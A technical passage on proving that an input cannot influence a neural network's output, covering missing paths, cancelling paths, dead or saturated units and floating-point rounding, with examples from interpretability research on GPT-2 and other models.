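To cover several runs, we draw one copy of the graph for each run and add an edge from z in each copy to x4 in the next. The new graph has no cycles, so the guarantee applies unchanged. If the number of runs is unknown, we can instead add an edge from z to x4 in the original graph. This creates a cycle, but a path search still works and covers any number of runs.

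Each token a language model generates becomes part of its next input, so a tiny effect in one pass can change the rest of the answer. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's first test, batching changed 0.19% of single predictions. When they had a model write out answers to maths problems, 53.8% of the answers differed in at least one token between a batch of 1 and a batch of 32.

If the period includes training, the weights are no longer constants. Each training example then has a path to every later answer through the weights it helped change.

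### Inputs that change together

The proof assumes that one input changes while the others stay fixed. If the only way to change x3 also changes x4, y can change through a path from x4. In an earlier example, the temperature of a room determined both inputs. Someone who heats the room to raise x3 will see y fall, even though x3 has no path to y. The guarantee still holds, because that person changed the temperature, which is not in the graph. If we add temperature as a node with edges to x3 and x4, the graph contains the path temperature → x4 → b → y.

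The characters of a text are linked in a similar way, because software groups them into tokens before the model processes them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses a vocabulary in which an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it form a single token, so typing the quotation mark replaces the bracket's token with a different one. Later tokens have no path to earlier positions in the model's graph, but a later character can still change what the model computes at the position of an earlier one.

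### Deleted edges

The graph must describe the model that runs, not a simplified copy. Researchers who search for circuits discard edges with small effects, so a missing path in a circuit doesn't prove that the input has no influence in the original model. Khadka's experiments on GPT-2 small show that these small effects add up. For each of twelve behaviours, he ranked the model's roughly 32,000 edges, kept the top 3,000, and replaced the values on the others with values from a different prompt. On a scale from 0, for a model with every edge cut, to 1, for exact agreement with the full model, the resulting predictions scored between 0.85 and 0.99. The other 29,000 edges therefore had some effect together, although each ranked low. A missing path in a simplified copy counts as proof only if the copy replaces the original, as when Lachapelle and colleagues permanently disconnected an input.

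An edge with a weight of exactly zero can usually be deleted, because 0·x = 0 for every finite x. For example, if the program computed z = x3 + b + 0·x2, the graph would have an edge from x2 to z, but no finite value of x2 would affect z. In floating-point arithmetic, however, zero times infinity is NaN. An infinite x2 therefore makes z NaN, so x2 does influence z if the domain includes infinity. Sharpe's NaN test would also report this dependency, because zero times NaN is NaN.

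Infinite values occur in practice. The largest finite number in the common 16-bit format float16 is 65,504, and larger results become infinity. Before deleting the edge, we therefore have to show that the value it carries stays finite on the whole domain, or use software that skips the multiplication. Deletion also makes the guarantee depend on the current weights, since further training could make the weight non-zero unless something holds it at zero.

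### Merging numbers into tensors

Graphs of neural networks rarely have a node for every number. Most software treats a whole vector or matrix (a tensor) as one node. Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

p = 2·u + 0·v
q = 0·u + 3·v

Suppose a 2×2 diagonal matrix maps the inputs u and v to the outputs p and q. If u and v are always finite, we can delete the edges for the matrix's zero entries. The detailed graph then has only the edges u → p and v → q, and it shows that u cannot influence q. If we merge u and v into one node and p and q into another, a single edge joins the two nodes. The merged graph therefore has a spurious path from u to q.

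Every edge in the detailed graph either joins two merged nodes or lies inside one, so every detailed path has a counterpart in the merged graph. If the merged graph has no path from an input to an output, the detailed graph has none either, and the test remains conservative. Merging can create a cycle. In the running example, merging c and y would put d both after and before the merged node. The merged graph would then have no topological order, but the test would still be valid because the proof applies to the detailed graph.

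Spurious paths can make the test useless. For example, if the whole batch is one node, every user's request has a path to every answer. The batch checker avoids this by labeling every value in a tensor. It gives each user a number as a label and stores only the smallest and largest labels that reach each value, instead of the full set of users that the method in the previous section would store. If both labels are 3, only user 3 can have affected the value, and if they differ, at least two users may have.

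### Where trained networks lack paths

The causal mask is the clearest case in current language models. At each position in the text, an attention head computes a weighted average of values from positions in the text. Each position's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score. The mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are exactly zero. A later token therefore has no path to an earlier position, whatever parameters the model has learned. In a text of 1,000 tokens, this rules out influence for 499,500 of the million token-position pairs.

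Later positions can influence earlier ones through hidden channels despite the mask. Some software multiplies masked values by zero instead of skipping them, so an infinite value at a later position produces NaN at earlier ones. Thinking Machines Lab also notes that the order of additions for one token can depend on how many other tokens of the same text the server processes with it. Adding text at the end can then change the rounding at earlier positions, unless the kernels prevent it.

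In 2015, Germain and colleagues built a masked autoencoder with missing paths, and they chose which paths to leave out before training. In weight-sparse transformers, training determines which connections remain. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained such transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Their graph has an edge for each non-zero weight, and its nodes are mostly single neurons or channels, so it is much finer than a graph of heads and MLPs.

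The remaining connections are few enough to follow by hand. For example, to close a string in Python, the model must repeat the kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this uses two neurons and two attention channels. These four parts have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Averaged over 20 such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict text equally well.

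However, a missing edge in this graph shows only that there is no direct connection through a weight. The models contain other operations that link channels:

- A normalisation step divides each channel by a quantity computed from all the channels at that position.
- Another step keeps only the largest quarter of the values and sets the rest to zero, so whether one value survives depends on the others.
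- A dense table gives the most recent token a direct path to the score of every possible next token.

A complete computational graph has edges for all of these. Even without them, paths would spread quickly. Gao and colleagues leave each neuron with at least four non-zero weights. If every unit read from four others and no two shared a source, tracing back six steps would reach 4,096 units, twice the number of channels in their typical model. Their evidence that a circuit is complete therefore comes from experiments in which they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value and found that the model could still do the task.

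A non-zero weight does not prove influence either. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single non-zero weights from two sparse models, in which 98% to 99% of the weights are zero, and measured the effect on the model's prediction error. The effects ranged from more than 0.001 to less than 0.000001, and they could not distinguish the smallest from measurement noise.

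Sparse models also need more computation than dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much, and consider them unlikely ever to reach the frontier. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes it as difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

The test rules out far less in dense transformers. Suppose GPT-2 small processes 1,000 tokens and predicts the next one. All 1,000 tokens have a path to that prediction. The model's heads and MLPs compute 156,000 results across these positions, and only about 8% have no path to the prediction. These are the last layer's results at the first 999 positions, which no later layer can carry to the final position.

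## Paths whose effects cancel

An input with a path to an output may still have no influence on it. One reason is that its effects along several paths can add up to zero, as they do for x1 and y in the running example.

### Adding up the paths

In a linear network, each computed node is a weighted sum of its arguments, plus a constant. Suppose one input rises by 1 while the others stay fixed, and let T(v) be the resulting change in node v. T is 1 for that input and 0 for the other inputs. For a computed node,

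T(v) = Σ w(u → v)·T(u)

where the sum runs over the arguments u of v, and w(u → v) is the weight on the edge from u to v.

The path product of a path is the product of the weights along it. Suppose that, for every argument u of v, T(u) is the sum of the path products over all paths from the input to u. Multiplying T(u) by w(u → v) then gives the sum over all paths that enter v from u. Every path to v enters v from exactly one argument, so adding these sums over the arguments counts each path once. By induction in topological order, T(v) is the sum of the path products over all paths from the input to v, which is the path-sum rule.

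The running example is not a linear network, but neither path from x1 to y passes through a ReLU, so the rule applies to x1:

2·3 + 3·(−2) = 6 − 6 = 0

The connectivity matrix of Lachapelle and colleagues uses absolute weights, so it gives 12 here. It would also give 12 if the program computed y = 3a + 2b + 5d, where x1 does change y by 12 per unit. A method that discards the signs of the weights cannot distinguish the two programs.

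*CoNNect* (Franssen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure for pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting weights. To avoid cutting the inputs off from the outputs, it divides each absolute weight by the total for its layer, multiplies the results along each path and adds up the products. The sum is at most 1, and it is zero only if no path is left. For the two paths from x1, it is 0.4·0.6 + 0.6·0.4 = 0.48, even though their effects cancel. This is reasonable for pruning, where the aim is to keep paths available.

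Changing any one of the four weights breaks the exact cancellation. If the program computed a = 2.01·x1 instead of 2·x1, the sum would be 2.01·3 − 6 = 0.03, and x1 would influence y. The effect is small per unit of x1, but it accumulates over a wide domain, so moving x1 from 0 to 1,000 would change y by 30.

Cancellation also depends on whether the other variables are free to change. If an experimenter fixes b, only the path through a is left, and y changes by 6 per unit of x1, whereas fixing a instead gives a change of −6.

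### Slopes that vary with the input

In a nonlinear network, the path-sum rule holds for derivatives. The chain rule replaces each edge's weight with a slope, which is the derivative of the node's function with respect to the value arriving along that edge, taken at the current input. The derivative of the output is then found by multiplying the slopes along each path and adding the products. Since the slopes vary with the input, this sum can be zero at one input and not at another.

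The function g(x) = x² − x has two paths from x to the output, one through the square and one directly to the subtraction. Their slopes, 2x and −1, cancel at x = 0.5, but x still influences g, which falls from 0 at x = 0 to −0.25 at x = 0.5. Comparing two runs can also miss this influence, because g is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1. To show that an input has no influence on an interval, we need the slopes to cancel throughout it. If the function is continuous, this can fail at a few isolated points, such as the corner of a ReLU, without changing the conclusion.

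Nonlinear paths can cancel everywhere. For every x,

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x = 0

The three paths have slopes 1, 0 and −1 when x is positive, and 0, 1 and −1 when x is negative. The third path cancels the first when x is positive and the second when x is negative, so the input has no influence on the output over any domain, even though three paths connect them.

We could not see this from the weights alone. Multiplying the weights along each of the three paths gives 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 1 instead of 0. In the earlier example of the absolute value, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the products sum to 0 although x influences the output. So in a ReLU network, this sum doesn't prove whether an input influences the output. A ReLU network is linear only while the same units stay active, so we would have to check the sum separately for each pattern of active units that occurs in the domain. With n units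 there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns.

### Cancellation that holds for all weights

Some cancellations survive training because they come from the architecture. The attention mechanism contains one. For the current position, an attention head computes a query vector q, and for each position j that it can read, a key vector kⱼ. The score sⱼ is the dot product q·kⱼ, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

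pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

Adding a constant t to every score multiplies each exponential and their total by exp(t), so the weights stay the same.

Some models add a learned vector β, the key bias, to every key. For a given query q, this adds q·β to every score. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the output of softmax, so the key bias has no effect on the attention weights. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) derives this and concludes that the key bias is redundant. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) treats this property of softmax as well known and notes that key biases are never needed. GPT-2 small nevertheless has 768 key-bias parameters in each of its 12 layers, so 9,216 of its parameters have paths to the output but no influence on it.

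The path-sum rule shows where the cancellation happens. A small rise in a position's own score changes its weight at the rate pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), and a small rise in another position's score changes that same weight at the rate −pⱼpₖ. With two positions of equal weight, these rates are 0.25 and −0.25. In general, the rates across all positions sum to zero because the weights sum to 1.

The earlier copying construction made every reachable input influence the output by replacing the node functions. Training changes only the weights and leaves the softmax in place, so it cannot give this key bias any influence.

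Rotary position encoding, which many newer models use, removes the cancellation. It rotates each key by an angle that depends on the key's position. If the model adds the bias before the rotation, the bias raises different scores by different amounts and can influence the output.

Layer normalisation contains a similar cancellation. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, then divides by their standard deviation. Adding t to every coordinate also raises the mean by t, so the differences and the standard deviation stay the same. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 coordinates, the subtraction gives each coordinate one path from itself with slope 767/768 and 767 paths from the others with slope −1/768, and these slopes sum to zero. Every component of GPT-2 small takes its input from the residual stream through layer normalisation, and so does the final output. A component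 that added the same number to all 768 coordinates would therefore not influence any later component or the output. Many newer models divide by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so a common shift does not cancel in them.

Whether an input has an influence also depends on which output is measured. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. An input that adds the same amount to every logit influences all the logits but none of the probabilities. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) therefore measures the effect of removing components by the margin, the gap between the logit of the predicted token and that of its strongest rival. On some models, the predicted token's logit and the margin changed in opposite directions up to 45% of the time.

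### What rounding leaves behind

Terms that cancel in exact arithmetic may not cancel in floating-point arithmetic. The expression 0.1·x + 0.2·x − 0.3·x is zero for every real x, but in double precision, the usual 64-bit format, it gives 0 at x = 0 and about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ at x = 1. So x influences the program's output even though it does not influence the formula's value.

Half of this residue arises because binary numbers cannot represent 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 exactly, so the stored weights sum to about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ rather than zero. The other half comes from rounding the sum of the first two terms. If the program computes 0.1·x − 0.3·x + 0.2·x instead, only the first half remains.

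The residue is not always tiny. In the running example, when x4 is 1, y should be −2 for every x1. At x1 = 10²⁰, b should be 3·10²⁰ + 1, but rounding loses the 1. Both 3a and 2b are then computed as 6·10²⁰, so y comes out as 0. Moving x1 from 0 to 10²⁰ therefore changes y from −2 to 0. An algebraic proof of cancellation applies to the executed program only if the proof also accounts for rounding, or if the domain keeps the numbers within a range where the arithmetic is exact.

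### Opposing contributions in language models

Paths in trained language models oppose each other a great deal, but the measurements show that they cancel only partially. Oskin's evidence comes from the residual stream, which adds up what the components write, so a logit is a sum of positive and negative contributions. Oskin treated each MLP neuron and each channel of an attention head as one component. Across 18 models, the contributions that pushed against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as the net contribution.

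The difference between signed and absolute sums matters as much here as it did for x1. One of the models, which Oskin trained using the design of GPT-2 small, has 46,080 components. The strongest 53 are typically enough to reach 90% of the net contribution, but reaching 90% of the absolute total takes 23,971.

These contributions describe only the last edge of each path, from a component to the output. Removing a component also changes what later components compute. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 strongest components, the logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions. By the path-sum rule, the paths through later components offset about half of the direct effect. Researchers call this self-repair because the rest of the model seems to compensate for the removal.

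In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers oppose each other in five of seven model families, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. They measured the cosine of the angle between the vector one layer adds to the stream and the vector the next layer adds. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. It averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4 for some pairs of layers. To check that the second layer was responding to the first, they scaled the first layer's contribution to between zero and twice its normal size, and the opposition grew roughly in proportion to it.

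They also calculated how the second layer responds to small changes in particular directions. The stream carries such a change past the layer unaltered, and the layer adds λ times the change, so the result is 1 + λ times the original change. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest directions in the first layer's contribution fell into two groups, one with λ near −1, where the second layer almost completely cancels the change, and one with λ near 0.5, where it reinforces the change. Even where λ is −1, the change can have influence, because attention heads in the second layer can copy it to later positions before it disappears from the stream.

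This opposition is learned, unlike the cancellation in softmax. In the model OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent pattern after 5% of training, but one had begun to appear by 21%. They suggest that a layer produces several interpretations of a token and the next layer removes the wrong ones, but they have not tested this.

### Counterweights

Self-repair might be a reaction to damage, or it might be opposition that was already there. A deletion gives only one comparison, so it cannot easily distinguish the two. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) instead varied the signal in steps. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. They paired each statement with one that differed in a single fact and had the opposite truth value. They measured a model's verdict as the gap between the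 logits for the right and wrong answers. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried just over half of that gap.

They then set the core to a series of doses. At dose +1 it has its normal value for the statement, at −1 it has its value for the partner, and at 0 it is halfway between. At each dose they measured how much a later unit supported the verdict. To do so, they replaced the unit's value with its value for the partner statement, under the matching dose, and recorded how far the gap fell. A negative result means that the unit opposed the verdict. To these results they fitted a line,

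contribution = own + γ·dose

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core. If γ is positive, the unit passes the core's signal on. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, which works against the core's signal.

Of the 81 later units examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 passed the signal on. For one counterweight neuron in Mistral, the fitted contribution is −0.79 with the core at its normal value, −0.39 at the halfway point and almost exactly 0 with the core fully swapped. The neuron opposes the verdict in the undamaged model, and weakening the core reduces this opposition. Deleting the core therefore removes its support for the verdict but also some of the opposition, so the verdict falls by less than the core's direct contribution.

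Self-repair could also arise because removing a component shrinks the stream, so the final normalisation enlarges what is left. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that this could account for at most 4.5% of the change in the three counterweights they checked. That figure applies to their graded swaps, and they note that the effect is real when researchers delete components outright.

The ratio of 52 to 16 is not an estimate for language models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues studied a single task and chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". The straight line is an approximation. It predicted doses left out of the fit reasonably well, but a curve predicted them better, and the response levels off beyond dose −1.

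Their controls illustrate the no-path guarantee. Sixteen other units were in the same layer as the core or an earlier one, so no path led from the core to them. Their activations changed by exactly zero at every dose, even in two units whose weights matched the core's output unusually well. The measured contributions of some of these units did change, by up to 0.21, because a unit's contribution depends on what later layers do with its value, and the core had changed those layers. So a change in a component's measured importance does not show that anything influenced the component itself.

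Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small, using a task for which researchers had already identified the relevant heads. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The core consisted of two name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. Seven of the ten relevant heads in later layers followed the fitted line, and all seven were counterweights.

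An eighth head had a curved response because most of the core's signal reached it through another counterweight. When the experimenters set that counterweight directly instead of letting it respond, the head's response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled, because the counterweight's response no longer cancelled most of the effect.

### Backups and small effects

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed three name-mover heads from GPT-2 small and tested it on the same task. The margin for the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, known as backups, had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response had offset part of the deletion's effect.

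A small program shows how a backup can hide an effect:

```
r = ReLU(1 − p)
output = p + r
```

For any p between 0 and 1, r equals 1 − p and the output is 1. The direct path from p has slope 1 and the path through r has slope −1, so p has no influence on the output in this range. When p is 1, r is 0, and removing r changes nothing. But when p is 0, removing r changes the output from 1 to 0. If we tested r only at p = 1, we couldn't distinguish it from a unit with no connection to the output.

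Gong and colleagues prove that more detailed measurements can fail in the same way, because a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, derivatives and removal effects in the intact model. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each head both with the name-movers present and with them gone, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It ranks a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method they tried that uses only the intact model.

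Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant components that become active, while Ahmad and colleagues think the backups' response is already present in the intact model. For this circuit, the evidence favours the second view, because the backups together contributed 0.57 before anything was removed, and those with a reliable slope already responded to small changes in the core. Ahmad and colleagues accept that truly dormant backups may exist elsewhere.

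A component's effect can also be small because many components do the same job. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave the model Qwen3-4B lists of sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant and "bar" for unpleasant, and had it label a new sentence. Removing any single head changed the margin by at most 0.14. Removing 20 of the heads that look up the right label lowered the margin by 0.74. Removing 24 heads that push against the most recent label raised it by 1.39, nearly tripling it.

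A small measured effect is therefore weak evidence of a missing connection, and the right follow-up depends on what may be hiding the effect. If paths may be cancelling, the experimenter can test them separately. In the running example, changing x1 does nothing to y, but changing only the value that x1 sends to a changes y by 6 per unit. If a backup may be hiding the effect, the experimenter has to remove several components at once. When Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers together with their backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

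## Paths blocked by zeros, dead units and saturation

A path can also transmit no change even when no other path cancels it. A path is blocked if some step on it never passes on a change for any input in the stated domain. In the running example, the path x2 → c → d → y is blocked at d. This is the only path from x2 to y, so x2 has no influence on y. Some steps block a path for all inputs, others only within a certain range, and many only near one particular input.

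### Multiplication by zero

The simplest blockage is a weight of exactly zero. It blocks the path for all finite inputs, but only until further training changes the weight.

A computed factor can also block a path. Many language models have gated units, which compute a gate g and a value u from the same input and multiply them to give h = g·u. If g is zero for every input in the domain, u has no influence on h. If g is zero only at the current input, u may still influence h. For example, suppose g and u are separate inputs and both are currently 0. Changing either one alone, by any amount, leaves h at 0. Yet both influence h, because raising one from 0 to 2 while the other is 1 raises h from 0 to 2.

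### Overwritten values

Amtoft and Banerjee (2007), in *A Logic for Information Flow Analysis with an Application to Forward Slicing*, discuss a two-line program in which h is secret and l is public:

```
l := h
l := 0
```

The first line copies the secret h into l, and the second overwrites l with 0. The final value of l is always 0, so h has no influence on it. A security type system, which forbids assigning secret data to a public variable, rejects the program because of the first line. They admit that no programmer would write this, but automatic program transformations can produce such code.

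Whether this program has a path from h to l depends on how we draw the graph. With one node per variable, there is an edge from h to l. With one node per assignment, the final l is a separate node with no arguments, so there is no path and the no-path guarantee applies. Amtoft and Banerjee's logic also accepts the program. After each statement, it records which variables are independent of which starting values. An assignment makes l independent of h if every variable on its right-hand side is independent of h, so assigning 0, which contains no variables, makes l independent of h. The logic would still reject the earlier program that copies h into l and then subtracts h, because h appears in the subtraction.

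If the second line runs only when some condition is true, the blockage holds only on the domain where the condition is true.

### Dead units

A ReLU unit applies ReLU to its pre-activation, which is a weighted sum of its arguments plus a constant. If the pre-activation is never positive on the domain, the unit is dead: it always outputs zero, so none of its arguments can influence the network's output through it.

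In the running example, d is dead for every real x2 because c is never negative, so d's pre-activation, −c − 1, is at most −1.

Other units are dead only on a bounded domain. The unit ReLU(x − 10) is dead on the interval from 0 to 1, where its pre-activation is at most −9, but it is alive when x is above 10. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) gives an example from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the share of dead units in one layer jumped from 20% to 56%. Most of these units were dead for some classes and alive for others.

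Blockage near a single input is much more common. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and ReLU gates. On average, 911 of the 5,632 units in a layer were active for a given token. The other 84% blocked every path through them at that token and at nearby inputs. Different tokens activate different units, so these blockages are weak evidence that a path is blocked over a wider domain.

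A dead unit also blocks the training signal, because the derivative of the error with respect to its weights is zero. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning researchers widely take a growing number of dead units as a sign that a network is losing its ability to learn. But dead units can revive, because their pre-activations keep changing. *A Piecewise-Linear Activation Function for Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) gives two reasons for this. Adam, a common training algorithm, bases each step partly on earlier derivatives, so the unit's weights keep changing for a while. The layers before the unit also keep changing, which changes the values it receives. Cetin and colleagues revived dead units deliberately by mixing a little random noise into their gate weights after every training step.

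### Units that are never active together

A path can be blocked even if none of its units is dead. Let s be any number from 0 to 1 and u any real number, and consider two units:

```
p = ReLU(s + u − 1)
q = ReLU(p − 2u)
```

The only path from s to q runs through p. Both units are active for some inputs:

| s | u | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

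However, p and q are never active at the same time. If u is zero or negative, s + u − 1 is at most zero, so p is 0 and q is −2u. If u is positive, p is at most u, so p − 2u is negative and q is 0. So q does not depend on s in either case.

Testing the two steps separately would not reveal the blockage. At u = 2, changing s changes p, and setting p to 5 by hand raises q from 0 to 1, but no s between 0 and 1 makes p that large. The blockage depends on this range, since at s = 6 and u = 2, p is 7 and q is 3. Within the range, raising the weight on the edge from p to q from 1 to any value up to 2, or lowering it, would also leave q unchanged.

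Checking paths one at a time can give the wrong answer if the functions jump. Suppose a program makes three copies of x, which is 0 or 1, and outputs the majority value. Changing one copy alone never changes the output, so each of the three paths appears to be blocked. But changing x changes all three copies, which changes the output. This cannot happen with continuous functions on an interval. If every path includes a step with zero slope at each point of the interval, the path-sum rule gives a derivative of zero throughout, so the output is constant. As with cancellation, isolated corners do not affect this conclusion.

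### Blockage survives small changes in the weights

The cancellation that hides x1 from y breaks if any one of its four weights changes slightly. The blockage of x2 is more robust. Write the unit as d = ReLU(w·c + b), where the program has w = −1 and b = −1. Changing them to −0.9 and −1.2 leaves d at zero for every x2. What matters is the sign of each number, given that c can take any value from zero up:

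| w | b | d as c rises from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | always zero |
| negative | positive | starts at b and falls to zero |
| positive | negative | zero at first, then rises |
| positive | positive | starts at b and rises |

Suppose we choose w and b independently at random, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Then the probability that both are negative, which makes d dead, is 1/4. If we choose the four weights on the paths from x1 at random from a continuous distribution, such as the normal, the probability that they cancel exactly is zero.

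Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) prove the general version in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*. A unit that takes input from n ReLU units is dead if its n weights and its constant are all negative, so the probability that it is dead is at least 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The probability can be higher because the earlier units may not produce every combination of non-negative values. The bound shrinks quickly as layers get wider. The chance that a network contains at least one unit that is dead for this reason is about 5% with ten layers of ten units each, and below 0.02% with twenty layers of twenty.

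A dead unit also makes its own weights irrelevant. Weights are quantities in the computation too, and if we draw them as nodes, w and b have paths to y. Yet small changes in them have no effect on y. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, study changes of this kind. Any ReLU network computes the same function if we reorder the units in a layer, or if we double a unit's incoming weights and constant and halve its outgoing weights. They call any other change of parameters that preserves the function a hidden symmetry. In networks with two or more hidden layers, the settings with hidden symmetries have positive measure, which means that they fill a region of the parameter space instead of a thin surface within it. The paper lists four ways in which they arise:

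- A unit is dead and stays dead under small changes of its weights, like d.
- Two units in neighbouring layers are never active together, like p and q, so the weight between them has no effect.
- A later ReLU erases differences that earlier layers produced. For example, ReLU(h − 5) turns every h below 5 into zero, so a parameter that affects h only in that range has no effect.
- The outputs of a layer never leave a flat subspace. For example, if two units always have the same output, the next unit can raise its weight on one and lower its weight on the other by the same amount without any effect.

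The last of these is really a cancellation, since changing just one of the two weights would alter the function.

To find out how common hidden symmetries are, they generated 5,000 random networks of each of several shapes. For each network, they estimated the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the function. A network that reaches the theoretical maximum shows no sign of hidden symmetries. At depth 4, 25% of networks reached it at width 5 and 66% at width 15. At depth 6, only 1% and 5% did at the same widths. Other networks often fell short by a multiple of the layer width. A dead unit should lower the estimate by twice the width, and a pair of units that are never active together should lower it by only one, so they suspect that the other two mechanisms were responsible.

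If all the units in a layer die, no input can influence anything after it. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, calculated how likely a random network is to escape this. For a network with k layers of n units, they found

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ ≤ P(alive) ≤ (1 − 2^(−n²−n))^(k−1)

The lower bound follows one data point through the network. Each unit is inactive for that point with probability 1/2, so a whole layer of n units blocks it with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The upper bound uses the sign argument again, because a layer is dead if all its n² weights and n constants are negative. With 100 layers, a network of width 2 has at most a 21% chance of being alive, while one of width 10 has at least a 91% chance. Rister and Rubin add that residual connections, which carry values around a layer, reduce the problem. In a transformer, a dead MLP blocks only the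 paths that run through it, and the residual stream still carries the rest.

### Smooth activation functions and saturation

Most current language models use activation functions that are not exactly flat on any interval. Cetin and colleagues note that recent designs have largely replaced ReLU with smoother functions such as SiLU, usually in gated units. SiLU multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with x, and GELU does the same with a slightly different number. Both are close to ReLU when x is far from zero, but they give small negative values for negative x, where ReLU gives zero. GELU(−1) is about −0.159 and GELU(−4) is about −0.00013.

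If d used GELU instead of ReLU, x2 would influence y. Increasing x2 from 0 to 3 would raise the term 5d from about −0.79 to about −0.0006, so y would rise by about 0.79. When Cetin and colleagues trained their model with SiLU, all 5,632 units in a layer had non-zero outputs, compared with the average of 911 for ReLU.

A saturated unit works on a flat part of its activation function, but "flat" often means nearly flat. The sigmoid, which is the multiplier in SiLU, is

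σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid σ(x) has a slope of 0.25 at x = 0 and only 0.000045 at x = 10, but it rises everywhere, so two different inputs always give different outputs in exact arithmetic. Saturation alone therefore makes an influence small without removing it, and a large weight further along the path can make it matter again. For example, between x = 10 and x = 11, σ(x) rises by 0.000029, but 10,000·σ(x) rises by 0.29.

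Counting saturated units requires choosing a threshold. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses a different one for each type of function. For example, it counts a ReLU unit as saturated when its output is near zero, and a unit using tanh, an S-shaped function like the sigmoid, when its output is near 1 or −1. A tanh unit that meets this threshold still passes on a small part of any change in its input.

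### Influence lost to rounding

In floating-point arithmetic, a saturated sigmoid can become exactly flat. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) lists double precision as storing 52 binary digits after the leading one, so the next number above 1 is about 1 + 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. At x = 40, e⁻ˣ is about 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸, so 1 + e⁻ˣ rounds to 1 and σ(40) is exactly 1. The same happens for every x above about 37, so on that domain x has no influence on the computed result. In formats with fewer digits, this happens at smaller x. The result is exactly 1 at x = 18 in single precision, which has 23 digits, and at x = 7 in the 16-bit format bfloat16, which has 7.

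For negative inputs, the influence persists over a much wider range, because floating-point numbers are much denser near 0 than near 1. In double precision, σ(−40) is about 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ and σ(−41) is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸, which the computer stores as different numbers.

Rounding can also turn GELU's small negative outputs into zero. A common formula for GELU is x·(1 + erf(x/√2))/2, where erf is the error function, which approaches −1 for large negative inputs. At x = −9, erf(x/√2) rounds to exactly −1 in double precision, so the formula gives 0 instead of about −10⁻¹⁸.

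Adding a small number to a much larger one can erase the small number's influence. In exact arithmetic, (x + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ equals x. In double precision, neighbouring numbers around 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so adding any x from −1 to 1 gives 10¹⁶ again, and x has no influence on the final result, which is always 0. At x = 3 the result is 4, so x does have an influence on a domain that also includes 3. The rounding residue described earlier is the opposite error, since it gives an input an influence that it lacks in exact arithmetic.

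*Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) calls this an absorption error and defines it as a + b = a for a non-zero b. According to *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025), it happens because the computer adds two numbers by first shifting the digits of the smaller one to the right until the exponents match, and it loses any digits that move past the available precision. *Analysis and Detection of Stagnation in Floating-Point Summation* (2026) distinguishes partial swamping, where some of the smaller number's digits survive, from total swamping, where none do. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 gives 256, so a running total of ones stops at 256 however many more follow. Changing any one of 300 ones to 0 therefore leaves the total at 256, while the same change in a list of 100 ones lowers the total from 100 to 99.

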